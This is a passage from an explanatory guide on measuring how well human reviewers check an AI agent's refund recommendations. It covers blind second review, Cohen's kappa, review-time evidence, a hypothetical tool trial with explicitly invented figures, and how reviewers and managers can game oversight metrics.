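### Checking ordinary cases

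Seeded errors test reviewers only on mistakes that somebody thought of, whereas blind second review uses real cases. A second person reads the full record of a randomly chosen exception without seeing the agent's recommendation, its summary or the first reviewer's decision. If the two people disagree, a third person settles the case without knowing who decided what.

The sample of decisions that second readers check has to include approvals and rejections in known proportions. Second readers also need the raw record, because a faulty summary could mislead both them and the original reviewer.

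Raw agreement overstates how well two people judge. If each of them refuses 90% of requests, they would agree 82% of the time by chance ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, expresses how much of the remaining distance they cover. With observed agreement $p_o$ and chance agreement $p_e$,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If the two reviewers agree on 91% of cases, kappa is only 0.5. Low agreement can come from an unclear returns policy as well as from careless reviewing. The policy is unclear in the coffee machine case, for example, where two careful people could count the 30 days differently.

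Average review time is easy to collect but almost useless. It is more useful to check whether reviewers slow down for hard cases. To do this, the organisation needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the reviewer, such as the time a blind second reader took or the number of conflicting records. If a reviewer spends six minutes on cases that took the second reader ten, and seven minutes on cases that took 30, she probably isn't adjusting her effort to the case. But she may also be very experienced, so the organisation should compare her accuracy on the two groups before drawing a conclusion.

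Very short review times are easier to interpret than long ones. A reviewer who takes five seconds to refuse a request cannot have read the long support history that the decision depended on, so there was no real review. A long time is much weaker evidence of real review, because the reviewer may have left the case open on the screen while doing something else.

When reviewers miss an error, the firm should compare what they saw with the raw log. Suppose they missed 40 errors, and in 26 of them the summary left out the deciding fact. Training the reviewers would do little to prevent those 26, so the firm would need to fix the tool. In the other 14, the summary included the deciding fact, and the firm should ask why reviewers overlooked it. To find omissions in cases that caused no trouble, someone can list the deciding facts in a random sample of logs before reading the summaries, then check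 whether the summaries include them.

The EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, publishes a checklist for assessing the features of human oversight, but warns that it is not a formal compliance tool. A firm can use such a checklist to spot missing training or a missing override button, but it needs measurements like the ones above to find out whether reviewers catch mistakes.

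### Comparing a tool with no tool

A firm that wants to know whether a new tool helps should test the tool and the old way of working on the same cases. Comparing last year's figures with this year's isn't enough, because the agent, the customers and the staff will also have changed.

Suppose the refund firm collects 120 closed exceptions, 40 of them with wrong recommendations. Before the trial, two people establish the right answers from the raw records. Each of the four reviewers then judges all 120 cases in random order, 60 with the new tool and 60 without it. For each case, two reviewers use the tool and the other two don't. At 13 minutes per case with the tool and 20 without, this takes each reviewer about 33 hours, or a working week.

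The results might look like this (all numbers invented):

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 52 of 80 (65%) | 50 of 80 (62.5%) |
| Right recommendations rejected | 16 of 160 (10%) | 8 of 160 (5%) |
| Average time | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong recommendation (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Overall accuracy rises from 82% to 84%, but that single score doesn't show where the gain comes from or how confident reviewers are when they are wrong. As in the Magentic-UI study, the whole gain comes from correct recommendations that reviewers no longer reject, and reviewers are more confident when they miss an error.

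A single accuracy score is even less informative at the real error rate. If the agent is wrong in 10% of exceptions, the same detection and false rejection rates give an accuracy of 87.5% without the tool and about 92% with it. Someone who approved everything unread would be right in 90% of cases, more often than careful reviewers without the tool.

The firm also shouldn't read too much into 80 judgements. The interval for the difference in detection runs from about 17 percentage points worse with the tool to 12 points better, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the tool is safe. The firm should decide beforehand how large a loss in detection it would accept to save seven minutes per case. If it will accept no more than five points, it needs about 1,430 judgements of wrong recommendations with the tool and as many without. Four people can't make that many judgements,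 but a vendor with many customers could collect them. The number needed may be higher, because repeated judgements by the same person or of the same case are less informative than independent ones.

Poor design choices can spoil the trial, whatever its size. The trial must include faulty summaries, which the asylum pilot removed. Reviewers should state their confidence before they learn the answer, and whoever grades the decisions shouldn't know which ones involved the tool. The firm should also count the time specialists spend on referred cases. Repeating the trial after a few months would show whether people still check as carefully once they are used to the tool.

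### Surveillance, gaming and easy mistakes

Logging every click and planting false cases is a lot of surveillance for people who are supposed to exercise independent judgement. It could make them anxious and defensive, and a reviewer who fears a bad score has a reason to refer every hard case to someone else. A manager can also draw the wrong conclusion from the data, as the algorithm did from the late arrival in the Dutch example. A reviewer who spends only six minutes on a hard case may have handled an identical one that morning.

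The rules on automated decisions can protect reviewers too. The ICO's examples of solely automated decisions with significant effects include setting a factory worker's pay from predictions of her productivity. A firm that automatically cut a reviewer's bonus for missing a seeded case could be making a similar decision. The AI Act's high-risk list also includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so software that ranks reviewers may itself need human oversight.

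A firm can get most of the benefit of seeded errors without scoring individual reviewers. It can tell reviewers in advance that it uses seeded errors, report results for the team, and share the details of a reviewer's misses only with her and her trainer. Small samples make individual rankings unreliable. The firm still needs some individual data, because a reviewer who approves dozens of cases within seconds of opening them may be harming customers, but it can investigate this without publishing rankings.

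People also adapt to whatever the firm measures. If the firm counts only caught seeds, reviewers can raise their score by rejecting more cases, so it has to report the false rejection rate as well. If it measures time spent, they can leave cases open. Reviewers may also learn to recognise seeds by an old product code or an odd customer name, and warn each other. Managers can cheat more easily than reviewers because they choose the seeds and can pick obvious ones, so someone outside the team should choose them instead.

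Even errors planted in good faith may be easier to catch than real ones. A person who plants an error by changing a date often leaves it inconsistent with another part of the record, while an agent's own mistake tends to come with a consistent and plausible explanation. A firm can use blind second reviews to check whether its planted errors are too easy. If reviewers catch 85% of the planted errors but only 50% of the real ones that second readers find, the planted errors are too easy and the firm should trust the lower figure. Copying real errors from past cases makes the test better, but only with mistakes that somebody eventually noticed. Neither test counts the errors that everyone missed, so the real detection rate is probably lower than both suggest.
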